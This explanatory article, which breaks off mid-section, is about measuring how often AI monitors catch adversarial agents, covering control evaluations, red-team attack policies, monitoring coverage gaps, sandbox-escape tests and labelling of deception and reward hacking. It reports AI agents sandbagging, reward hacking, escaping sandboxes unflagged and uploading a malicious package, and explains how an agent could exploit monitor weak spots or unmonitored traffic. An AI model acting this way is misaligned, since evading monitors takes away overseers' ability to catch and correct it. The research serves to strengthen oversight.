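# Estimating how often a monitor catches a capable adversarial AI

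## What a catch rate is, and which one to estimate

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own over many steps. It runs code, browses the web, edits files and sometimes works with other agents. Companies already use agents where errors have serious consequences, such as in financial services and AI research. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will always do what they intend, so they monitor it, usually with another AI model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this the typical arrangement.

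The monitor is the model that reads a transcript of one agent run. The transcript records the messages, the actions, the tool results and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the agent writes before or between its actions. Some monitors read only the actions, some only the chain of thought, and some both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The monitor then either flags the transcript, usually for a person to review, or lets it pass.

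Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published tests of their monitors in recent system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The usual figure is a catch rate, the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, or its complement, the share it misses. This rate is hard to estimate because nobody has a stock of real attacks by an agent that is not yet in use, and that agent may be trying to avoid being flagged. Two questions therefore recur throughout the subject: can anyone put a bound on a catch rate without knowing everything the agent might try, and what happens to the estimate once the agent is more capable than the monitor? Before addressing either question, an evaluator has to define what the catch rate is a percentage of.

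### Four counts and a threshold

Suppose a tester shows a monitor 10,200 transcripts and knows which of them are harmful. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless transcripts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the other 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false-alarm rate comes from the lower row, where the monitor flagged 200 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, or 2%.

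Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the monitor gives each transcript a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that it deserves a flag. The evaluators then set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. At a threshold of zero, the monitor flags everything, so both rates are 100%. A catch rate is therefore not evidence of skill unless it is reported with its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged four in five transcripts at random would match the 80% catch rate in the table, but its false-alarm rate would also be 80%.

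Even a 2% false alarm rate is high in practice. If a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a month and ten are harmful, the monitor in the table would catch eight of the ten and raise about 20,000 false alarms. A reviewer would open about 2,500 flagged transcripts for each harmful one. At five minutes each, the month's flags would take more than 1,600 hours to review. Developers therefore have a strong reason to raise the threshold until reviewers can read everything the monitor flags, and the catch rate that matters is the one at that threshold.

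*RSI Control* (2026), a study of covert sabotage by agents that do AI research, shows how much this can matter. Three monitors read transcripts of sabotage and of ordinary work, and their AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.94. AUROC, a common summary measure, is the chance that a randomly drawn attack gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When the threshold allowed only 2% false alarms, the same monitors caught between 56% and 81% of the attacks. A monitor can rank most attacks above most harmless runs and still miss many attacks at a strict threshold, because those attacks score below the highest-scoring few per cent of harmless runs.

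A reported catch rate should also state what the monitor could read. For two of the agents in *RSI Control*, the team could also show the monitors the agent's reasoning, and the catch rate at 2% false alarms rose from 64–87% to 91–99%. The choice of harmless transcripts also affects the false-alarm rate. METR drew its harmless runs from six tasks that would take a person between two minutes and four hours, such as looking up how many people voted in a recent presidential election. Real users make odder requests, so a threshold that produces 5% false alarms on tidy test tasks may produce more or fewer on theirs.

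### Where the harmful transcripts come from

The lower row of the table is easy to fill because harmless transcripts accumulate without effort. The upper row is hard to fill because, before release, there are no examples of the dangerous things a new agent will do in use, so testers have to make substitutes. The people or models who play the adversary are called the red team. They build an attack policy, a procedure that produces harmful transcripts. A control evaluation runs one or more attack policies against the monitor to measure how often harm goes unflagged. The method goes back to *AI Control*, a paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger.

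Each test case pairs a main task, an ordinary user request, with a side task, something harmful that the monitor is meant to prevent. The attacking agent is given both tasks. The monitor is given only the main task and the agent's actions, and has to detect whether the agent also did something harmful. As in *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, the harmless runs used for comparison come from the same agent given only the main task. The harmful and harmless runs share main tasks so that a monitor can't score well just by recognising the kind of work.

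Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of such a test in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. They imagined an AI developer that uses Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, as an internal agent for jobs such as writing infrastructure code. The monitor, which OpenAI had formerly used in production, ran on GPT-5.4. It reads each whole transcript after the agent has finished and flags suspicious ones for human review. In their main environment, the agent manages a company's cloud computing accounts. The main task might be to tidy up a cluster's configuration, and the side task might be to remove the rule that makes staff use a hardware key when they log in. Across 30 such pairs, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0%, depending only on the attack policy. A separate section discusses this spread.

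### An adversary chooses

In a test, evaluators assign the side task, but a real adversary would choose its own. This is the main reason a catch rate measured on accidents can't be applied to an agent that is trying to cause harm.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists several things a monitor should detect, including plain mistakes, unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. Mistakes do not depend on the monitor. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because the folder names were confusing would have done so with no monitor running. If testers collect a fair sample of mistakes and the monitor flags 97% of them, 97% is a reasonable forecast of its catch rate on next month's mistakes, as long as the work stays much the same.

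Suppose there are fifty kinds of harmful behaviour, all equally common as accidents. The monitor catches 99% of cases of forty-nine kinds and 10% of cases of the last, so its catch rate on accidents is 97.2%. An agent that wants to do harm and knows about the weak spot will use it every time, so the same monitor catches that agent's attempts only 10% of the time. If the agent only suspects where the weak spot is, and picks it half the time, the catch rate is 54.5%.

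Let *m*(*s*) be the chance that the monitor misses strategy *s*, and *q*(*s*) the chance that the agent uses it. The miss rate is then the sum of *q*(*s*) × *m*(*s*) over the strategy space, which is all courses of action open to the agent, including those no tester has thought of. For accidents, *q* does not depend on *m*, and the sum is an average case. An adversary shifts *q* towards strategies with a high *m*, which can raise the sum as far as the largest single *m*(*s*), the worst case. Nobody expects a real agent to reach exactly that maximum. In a large enough strategy space, some course of action would presumably get past any monitor, so the literal worst case would always be a miss rate close to 100%. The useful number is somewhere between the average and worst cases, depending on what the agent can find out about the monitor and on its goals.

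Data from Griffin and colleagues illustrate the same effect on a small scale. For attacks by a model they had trained for the purpose, the miss rate averaged 20.8% over several side tasks. It was 0% for the side task about hardware keys and 33.3% for two others. An agent that could choose its side task, and had no other reason to prefer one, would choose one of those two. However, the intervals around those two figures are very wide (13% to 55% in one case), and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

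Reassuring figures from everyday use therefore need careful reading. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, objects that this tells outsiders little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Real incidents so far have also been fairly easy to catch. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. A monitor's record on such incidents measures how well it catches agents that hide badly or don't hide at all.

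Control evaluations are meant to estimate a catch rate nearer the worst case by having a red team choose the attacks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) states that the red team must be better at getting around the safeguards than the agent is, because otherwise the red team's failure is weak evidence that the agent would fail.

The red team has some advantages over a real agent. It can try again after a failed attack, whereas a real agent would probably get caught the first time. It can also use knowledge and access that the agent lacks, and get help from weaker AI models that it trusts. But the paper offers no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the agent, and leaves open whether this is even possible for sufficiently capable agents. Griffin and colleagues had an easier case because their agent was less capable than the monitor. In most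 deployments at leading developers, the agent is generally at least as capable as the monitor.

### Per action, per transcript or per campaign

An evaluator measuring against an adversary still has to decide which probability to estimate. This target quantity depends on several choices, including the unit.

An incident at Anthropic shows how much a catch rate per action can differ from a catch rate per transcript. During a cybersecurity test, a misconfiguration gave the model Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later ran its monitoring over the record. According to Griffin and colleagues, the monitoring flagged around 1% of actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. If a run has 200 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one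 flag is 87%. If the flags depend on something that all the actions share, the chance may be barely above 1%. Converting a rate per action into a rate per transcript therefore requires knowing how the flags depend on one another.

The same problem arises when an agent spreads its work over several runs, which together form a campaign. With a miss rate of 20.8% per transcript, a campaign of three transcripts goes entirely unflagged 0.9% of the time if the misses are independent, and 20.8% of the time if the monitor misses all three whenever it misses one. If one undetected success is enough and flags have no consequences, an agent that faces an independent 5% miss rate on each of twenty attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Acting on early flags protects the developer against such repeated attempts. *SHADE Arena*, a study of sabotage by AI agents, says it is crucial to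 know whether agents can evade monitoring over even a small number of harmful actions.

### All attempts or only the successful ones

The catch rate depends on which attempts are included in the denominator. Griffin and colleagues mainly report the miss rate among attempts that completed the side task, whether or not the agent also did its ordinary job. *RSI Control* likewise counts only attacks that achieved their side task. This restriction is reasonable because a failed attempt has done no damage.

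This rule also lets a red team improve its score by deliberately failing any attempt that the monitor is likely to flag, because failed attempts aren't counted. Griffin and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter miss rate, in which the denominator is all successes plus the failures that the monitor flagged. Their most heavily trained attacking model made 180 attempts and completed the side task in 83% of them, or about 149. The monitor missed 20.8% of these, about 31. The published percentages imply that it also flagged roughly 28 failed attempts. Adding those 28 to the denominator lowers the miss rate to 31 out of 177, or 17.5%, for the same monitor and the same transcripts.

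Neither formula is the correct one. Ignoring flagged failures overstates the agent's ability to evade the monitor, because an agent that tries something terrible, fails and is flagged has still given itself away. But a reviewer may mistake a half-finished attempt for an honest error, and the formula that counts flagged failures treats every one as fully incriminating. The gap between the two figures widens when attacks fail more often. In a second environment, a set of software jobs called LinuxArena, the attacking model completed only about half of its side tasks, and at one stage of its training, changing the denominator lowered the miss rate from 0.7% to 0.3%. Those rates are based on fewer than one missed transcript on average, so the ratio between them is only indicative.

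Anyone estimating a catch rate also has to decide whether to count refusals as attempts. AISI tested whether models could get out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the most weakly protected sandbox without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was below 15%. But the 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to make the attempt. If those are counted, undetected escapes come to about 16% of all runs. The 45% also includes failed escapes in its denominator, so it is not a miss rate as the table defines it. The miss rate among successful escapes alone must be at least 45%.

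### What the agent does, or what it could do

Whether to leave out refusals depends on the purpose of the estimate. AISI's 45% is evidence of how capable the model is when it tries. The 16% is closer to how often the instruction in that test led to an undetected escape. It depends heavily on the model's unwillingness, which could change with the next round of training or a differently worded request.

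Most earlier work on control evaluations aimed to measure ability. Nobody can settle whether the agent is "trying" to get around its safeguards, so the evaluator assumes that it is and measures how well it would do. Griffin and colleagues quote an earlier paper, by several of the same researchers, that describes the result as "a conservative upper bound of the sabotage abilities" of the agent. If a determined version of the agent cannot get past the monitor, its actual motives hardly matter. However, the bound holds only if the test brings out the agent's full ability. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation, and it can fail because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model held back.

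Griffin and colleagues instead treat the agent as a known model with fixed weights. The uncertainty is about what dangerous thing, if any, it will do once it is in use. This definition leaves out the agent's intentions, and the Mythos 5 incident supports leaving them out. The model was working on a test that its testers had set, and they had told it that it had no internet access. Nobody had instructed it to hide anything from a monitor, yet the monitoring flagged few of its actions. According to Griffin and colleagues, no monitor evaluation had caught this failure beforehand. An evaluation that tests only for skilled sabotage can miss harm that arises in other ways.

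Their target quantity is the probability that, if this agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. This definition settles most of the choices above. The unit is the transcript, so a flag anywhere in the run counts as a catch. The behaviour is whatever this agent would actually do. In a campaign of several attempts, only the first dangerous transcript counts, because what follows depends on whether the monitor catches it. If it does, people can investigate and perhaps withdraw the agent before it acts again. If it doesn't, later transcripts come from an agent that has already got away with a dangerous action. An average over the whole campaign would mix these situations.

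The definition assumes that a dangerous action occurs, so the catch rate has to be combined with a separate estimate of how likely that is. The definition also counts catches that come too late to prevent damage, as can happen when a monitor reads the transcript only after the run. If a model's weights are stolen, an alarm an hour later may be of little use.

The greater trouble is that nobody can sample from it. What Griffin and colleagues actually measured is the miss rate on transcripts made by their attack policies, in test environments, for side tasks of their own choosing. The agent's real first dangerous action would come from its ordinary instructions in a real company, and might resemble none of the side tasks. They say openly that a measured miss rate cannot simply be read as the miss rate in deployment. I would rather have a target that is honest and out of reach than

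 one that is convenient and beside the point, because with the former the distance still to cover is at least in plain view.

### METR's four questions

Even with a perfect catch rate, a developer would still be exposed if the agent did damage somewhere the monitor didn't cover. In October 2026, METR proposed that assessments of monitoring should cover four questions, which Griffin and colleagues adopt as their framework: which agents are monitored, whether agents can break the monitor, whether they can hide attacks from it, and whether they can get an attack past the humans even after a flag. The catch rate is relevant only to the third question.

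Coverage can be measured, as outside researchers recently did at OpenAI. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the company's internal monitoring with access to its code and staff. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe the exercise, which mainly tested coverage and whether agents could disable or subvert the system. The researchers did not aim to produce a catch rate. They estimated that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. This figure applies to models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

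The average hides large differences between kinds of agent. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's internal coding agents, was eligible. Training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, had no monitoring when the review began. The monitor also did not read all eligible traffic. From May to July, a gap left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread, so the monitor read roughly 89% of all Codex traffic in that period. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they fixed it during the exercise.

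If harmful runs were spread evenly over all traffic, the overall catch rate would be the monitor's catch rate multiplied by its coverage. At OpenAI's estimated coverage, the monitor in the table, with its 80% catch rate, would catch between 60% and 75% of all harmful runs. But an adversary does not spread its runs evenly. If it knows which traffic goes unread and can act there, the catch rate is zero, however well the monitor scored in tests.

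The question about breaking the monitor arises because every catch rate assumes that a monitor is running and that the transcript accurately records what the agent did. Rein argues that developers should treat the transcript of a potentially adversarial agent as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure. The exercise at OpenAI found several weaknesses that could make these assumptions false, and OpenAI told the evaluators that it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards. Control evaluations don't reveal such weaknesses, because the testers give the monitor a complete transcript.

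After a monitor flags a transcript, other software often filters it before a human reviews it. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. The two numbers can differ because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If the filters discarded a quarter of the true flags, an 80% catch rate would fall to 60%. The reviewer must then see enough in the transcript to justify stepping in. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment, and the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitor sends to human review.

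## Collecting and labelling examples of misconduct

A genuine example of misconduct for testing a monitor would show the agent that is about to be released doing something dangerous under its ordinary instructions. Alignment tests before release already try to draw out such behaviour, so an agent that passes them has produced few examples to collect. Griffin and colleagues write that there may be no way to sample genuine misconduct from such a model in advance. Misconduct by an earlier model helps only partly, since the new agent may misbehave differently.

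Evaluators use substitutes for misconduct by a capable adversarial AI: agents told or trained to misbehave, rewritten or invented transcripts, violations planted in ordinary tasks, and the few real incidents on record. Someone then has to label each example as harmful or harmless, which is difficult.

### Five substitutes

The easiest method is to tell a model to misbehave, then delete the instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. The tool outputs in the transcript are real, and the tester knows what the model was asked to do. METR (2025) produced most of the misconduct in its MALT dataset this way. MALT contains 10,919 agent transcripts on software and research tasks, of which 1,505 come from prompted runs, mostly of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

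The agents in these runs often wrote in their reasoning that they had instructions to sabotage the task. METR had a second model edit those remarks out, and put the harmless transcripts through the same editor so that signs of editing would not give away the harmful ones. A check of a hundred runs found no wrong edits. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler misconduct. Prompting also worked poorly for producing examples of reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

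*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports similar trouble getting models to deceive without training, and adds prompts that encourage deception. The deceptive answers were shorter on average than the truthful ones, so a classifier could score above chance by measuring length.

If a model is trained to misbehave, its transcripts contain no instruction to misbehave that has to be deleted. Researchers call such a model a model organism. But the training can damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 released models that another team had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's. Their reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot tell it from the original's. Using a different method to train in the same rules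 recovered much of the loss. A tester who checks only how often a model shows the planted behaviour will miss this damage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training also leaves traces in a model's internals that reveal the training's purpose, which is a problem for detectors that read those internals. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removes the traces.

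Rewriting a transcript gives the tester more control. Griffin and colleagues started from successful attacks and had a model revise the reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results. They did not run the revised tool calls, so the final transcript describes events that never took place. Another model judged whether the revised actions would still have completed the side task.

Some transcripts are invented from scratch. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 of them, in which agents steal model weights, sabotage research or read data without permission. One model wrote each transcript and a second judged its realism, and they repeated this until it passed. This method can portray acts that nobody would let an agent commit in a test. However, the transcripts' realism is limited by how well the judging model can tell realistic transcripts from unrealistic ones.

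A tester can also plant a violation in an otherwise ordinary task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) kept changes to the task small, hid any injected instructions from the scanner under test, and made up to three variants of each violation. The tester knows exactly what is wrong in each transcript. But this method only covers violations the tester thought of, which is a weakness when testing how a monitor handles unexpected ones.

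Real incidents avoid that weakness. MALT includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. METR found them by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and having models sort transcripts. It then reviewed each case by hand. Cases that left no such sign are missing, so a monitor's catch rate on the collection is probably higher than it would be across all cases. METR also looked for unprompted sandbagging and found none beyond a few agents that gave up early.

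The choice among these sources changes the result considerably. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) put reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six models as detectors on six of those datasets. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain agents using tools over many steps. The four strongest models tested on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest, and their catch rates at the same threshold were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The sources differ in length, task, type of misconduct and labelling, so it is unclear which differences caused the drop. A developer who tested only on the short, simple examples would still have overestimated the catch rate on agents by about 25 to 28 percentage points.

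### What makes a label true

Some misconduct can be labelled from the action alone, whatever the agent intended. For example, a program can check the configuration to see whether an agent has removed the rule that makes staff log in with a hardware key. Labels still go wrong when there are too many transcripts to read. METR left 8,229 presumed harmless runs unreviewed and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If all of these roughly 490 mislabelled runs contained real misconduct, a monitor that flagged 80% of them and no harmless runs would appear to have a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. METR avoided this by scoring monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

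Errors among the examples labelled harmful distort the measured catch rate. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a model labelled short transcript segments as hacking or not, with an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. F1 combines the share of segments labelled as hacking that really are hacking with the share of all hacking segments that the labeller finds. If both were 0.784, more than a fifth of the segments labelled as hacking would be harmless. A perfect monitor would not flag those, so its measured catch rate would be about 78%.

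Other labels depend on why the agent did something. In one MALT transcript, an agent gives up after using about half of its token budget, on a task that people and other models had completed. That might be sandbagging or an ordinary failure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need of strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and it describes three obstacles.

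A deceptive behaviour may be a reflex rather than a plan. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator without any idea of what the predator believes, whereas a poker player bluffs based on what they think their opponent believes, and would play differently if that view changed. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned something closer to a reflex. Researchers need to tell the two apart because a detector that catches reflexive deception may miss planned deception. To do so, they have to vary what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

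A model that appears to lie may also be role-playing. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, tells the model it is an agent guarding a secret facility where something has gone wrong, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but added descriptions of its own posture and voice, as in a novel. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts resembled what they would see in real use, and most found them much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt was likely to have, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

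Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie can be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and with the MASK characters, a single request to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. They conclude that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. A dataset would therefore be wrong to label its answer as a lie.

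### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found each useful but insufficient alone. One is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be untrue. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes in that context and decide whether a line spoken in character counts as false.

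Another way to label transcripts is to use the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But if the model deceives without writing out its intent, this method labels the transcript honest. A test built on these labels therefore cannot distinguish a detector that picks up deception from one that picks up only deceptive wording. Future models may also plan more without writing it down.

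Researchers can also fine-tune a model so that they know what it believes or how it will behave. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes the model's actions, and may teach it only automatic responses. Training on invented documents can implant a false belief, but it sometimes fails, and researchers have to check whether it worked by questioning the model as they would any other. If they have also trained the model to conceal the belief, its denials are no longer much evidence that the belief is absent.

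Researchers can study models in real use instead of staged conversations. Actions there have consequences, such as when an agent alters the tests that its code must pass. Smith and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this approach. But real episodes have more competing explanations than staged ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. The last workaround is to develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on complex ones. It might, but nobody can confirm that without the complex examples that researchers lack.

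These difficulties are less serious for a monitor that looks for harmful acts than for a lie detector. Griffin and colleagues don't include intentions in the quantity they estimate, so they don't need to label motives. They matter again when someone uses the measured rate to predict how well the monitor would do against an agent that is really scheming, because an agent asked to play a villain may give itself away in ways that an agent acting for its own reasons would not.

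### Traces of the test's construction

An artefact is a feature of a test transcript that comes from how the testers made it. Prompts for control evaluations often refer to a "main task" and a "side task". Griffin and colleagues found that agents repeat these words in their reasoning, and even in code comments and variable names. After the prompt is deleted, the monitor sees an agent pursuing a "side task" that nobody requested, and it often quotes the phrase when explaining why it flagged the transcript. Agents also borrow the tester's description of the harm. An agent told to "exfiltrate" model weights is more likely to use that verb than one that came up with the idea itself. Both artefacts tend to make the catch rate look too high. Testers can filter out a particular phrase, but it is much harder to remove all the language an agent has picked up from its instructions.

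Artefacts can also make the catch rate look too low. In some transcripts, deleting the prompt made the misconduct look like an honest mistake, and the monitor missed it. Whether such a miss counts against the monitor depends on whether agents make that kind of mistake in real use. Real misconduct can also have features that tests lack. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's reasoning swayed the monitor, and Griffin and colleagues know of no published attack policy that had produced such reasoning. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that artefacts bias the estimate in a safe direction, or that removing the known ones leaves a realistic test.

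### A word counter that beats most monitors

Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, measured how much a classifier could gain from such traces alone. They studied a widely used dataset of solutions to programming problems, in which some solutions are honest and others contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes the code give a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose, though the code still passes the tests.

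Their classifier counts words and pairs of words in a program, with the comments removed, and doesn't run the code. On the standard test set of 1,375 programs its AUROC was 0.806, higher than 20 of 24 open-weight models prompted to act as monitors, whose median was 0.610. The comparison somewhat favoured the classifier, because it was trained on the dataset's own training problems. A second classifier used none of the code, only a problem's difficulty, its number of test cases and the length of its statement, and reached 0.766.

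Both results come from how the dataset was built. People wrote the honest solutions and language models wrote the backdoors, so coding style reveals the label. A problem also counts as backdoored in the test set only if the attack on it worked. Attacks work more easily on problems with few test cases, and the backdoored problems have about 21 test cases on average, compared with 39 for the honest ones.

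To separate the code author's style from the sabotage, Debsarkar and Nahata had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, write both honest and backdoored solutions. They combined these with the originals on 99 problems where both backdoors worked by the dataset's definition. They also ran Sonnet 5 as a monitor on nearly all the same programs. The scores are AUROCs.

| Honest code by | Backdoors by | Word counter | Sonnet 5 monitor |
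|---|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

The word counter did best where the two authors' styles differed most, but the monitor's scores did not follow this pattern. Changing who wrote the honest code barely changed the monitor's score against the older models' backdoors, so this monitor seems to have relied on the flaws in the code. Debsarkar and Nahata show that it is possible to score well on this dataset without finding any sabotage, though they do not show that any published monitor relies on the shortcuts. The risk is greatest for a monitor trained or tuned on such data, because it has had the chance to learn the shortcut.

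Using one author for both classes did not fully solve the problem. The word counter still scored 0.749, partly because asking for a backdoor led Sonnet 5 to lay out its programs differently. The score fell to 0.693 when the honest solutions came from nearly the same prompt as the backdoored ones. Using one author made a clearer difference at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms. On problems where both backdoors were real, the word counter caught 36% of the older models' backdoors when the honest code was human-written, but only 4% of Sonnet 5's backdoors when Sonnet 5 had also written the honest code.

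The labels had faults too. Of the 172 backdoored programs in the standard test set, 17 went wrong only on inputs that the problem's rules forbid, where no answer counts as wrong, and 7 failed a public test. Such faults can distort a comparison between attackers. At a 2% false alarm rate, the Sonnet 5 monitor appeared to catch 77% of the older models' backdoors and only 37% of Sonnet 5's. On the 54 problems where both the older model's backdoor and Sonnet 5's passed stricter checks, the figures were 78% and 61%, a gap only just distinguishable from zero. Some of the change comes from dropping problems, but much of Sonnet 5's apparent skill at hiding flaws came from programs that were labelled as backdoored but had no real flaw.

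In four of the five agentic settings that Debsarkar and Nahata examined, the number of characters in a transcript alone helped to separate harmful from harmless examples, with an AUROC of up to 0.802, even though the same three models had produced both.

### The precedent of human lies

Researchers who build software to detect human lies from text have had these problems for decades. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this work and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

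Only about one report in eight used statements that someone could check, such as descriptions of a video the researchers also had. More often, researchers told participants to lie or to tell the truth and assumed they complied. In the meta-analysis, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with this unverifiable ground truth than with verifiable ground truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie or be truthful may make the two groups more distinct than they are in real life. Where researchers inferred the labels from a plausible outside sign, such as a court's decision, accuracy was 5.2 points lower, as would be expected if the labels were noisy. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

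These associations come from studies that differ in many other ways, and the studies examined human statements rather than agent transcripts. But a participant told to lie is in much the same position as an agent told to misbehave. About a quarter of the reports also used a collection of hotel reviews that closely resembles the programming dataset. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fakes, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a review came from.

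### Checking a test set

The easiest check is to run classifiers that cannot understand the task. Debsarkar and Nahata recommend reporting every monitor's score alongside those of a word counter, a classifier that sees only facts about the task, and a measure of length. Rerunning these baselines with shuffled labels shows how high they can score by chance. If the baselines do well, the same model should write both the misconduct and the harmless examples from the same prompt, and the choice of harmless examples should not depend on whether an attack succeeded.

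A detector can get a high pooled score by separating easy harmful examples in one source from easy harmless ones in another, so Quan and colleagues also report the average of the scores within each source. Debsarkar and Nahata compared the lengths of agent transcripts only within the same main task. Evaluators also need to check that the harm in every harmful example is real. This matters most when they compare attackers, because a stronger attacker's examples may fail the check more often, as Sonnet 5's did.

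Wang and colleagues offer a test of whether training a model to misbehave has changed its reasoning. They give a judge a few examples of reasoning from the original and the trained model, then ask which model wrote each new sample. Accuracy near 50% means that the judge cannot tell the two models' reasoning apart.

A blind comparison applies the same idea to whole transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a judging model receives one transcript from a test and one from a real user and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the test transcript ranks higher, and 50% means the judge does no better than chance. The team also repeated the comparison without system prompts and tool definitions to see how much of the result was due to those alone.

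Real transcripts are mostly harmless, so a judge asked to tell a test from a real transcript could pick the one in which the agent misbehaves. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore includes 10 sessions with labelled misconduct among its 30 real ones. Its tests continue real sessions, so the researchers can also compare each test's win rate with the original session's and attribute any drop to the test.

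The judge should be at least as capable as the monitor. A weaker judge may pass transcripts with artefacts that the monitor can recognise, and the catch rate would then partly measure how well the monitor detects tests.

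## How much effort to put into the simulated attacks

A test set with accurate labels and no artefacts can still give a misleading catch rate if its attacks are weak. Stronger attacks take more work, so evaluators have to decide how much effort to put in. Griffin and colleagues measured how much this choice changes the result. They kept the agent, monitor and tasks fixed, and varied only the method of generating attacks and the effort put into each method.

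### The same monitor under rising pressure

The monitor was again OpenAI's former one, running on GPT-5.4 with a prompt OpenAI supplied, and the tasks were the 30 cloud-computing ones. In the attacks that took the least effort, the agent's model followed instructions the team had written before getting access to this monitor. The team then revised such instructions over two rounds. It also trained a copy of the agent's model by reinforcement learning, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, edit transcripts of attacks that had already completed their side task.

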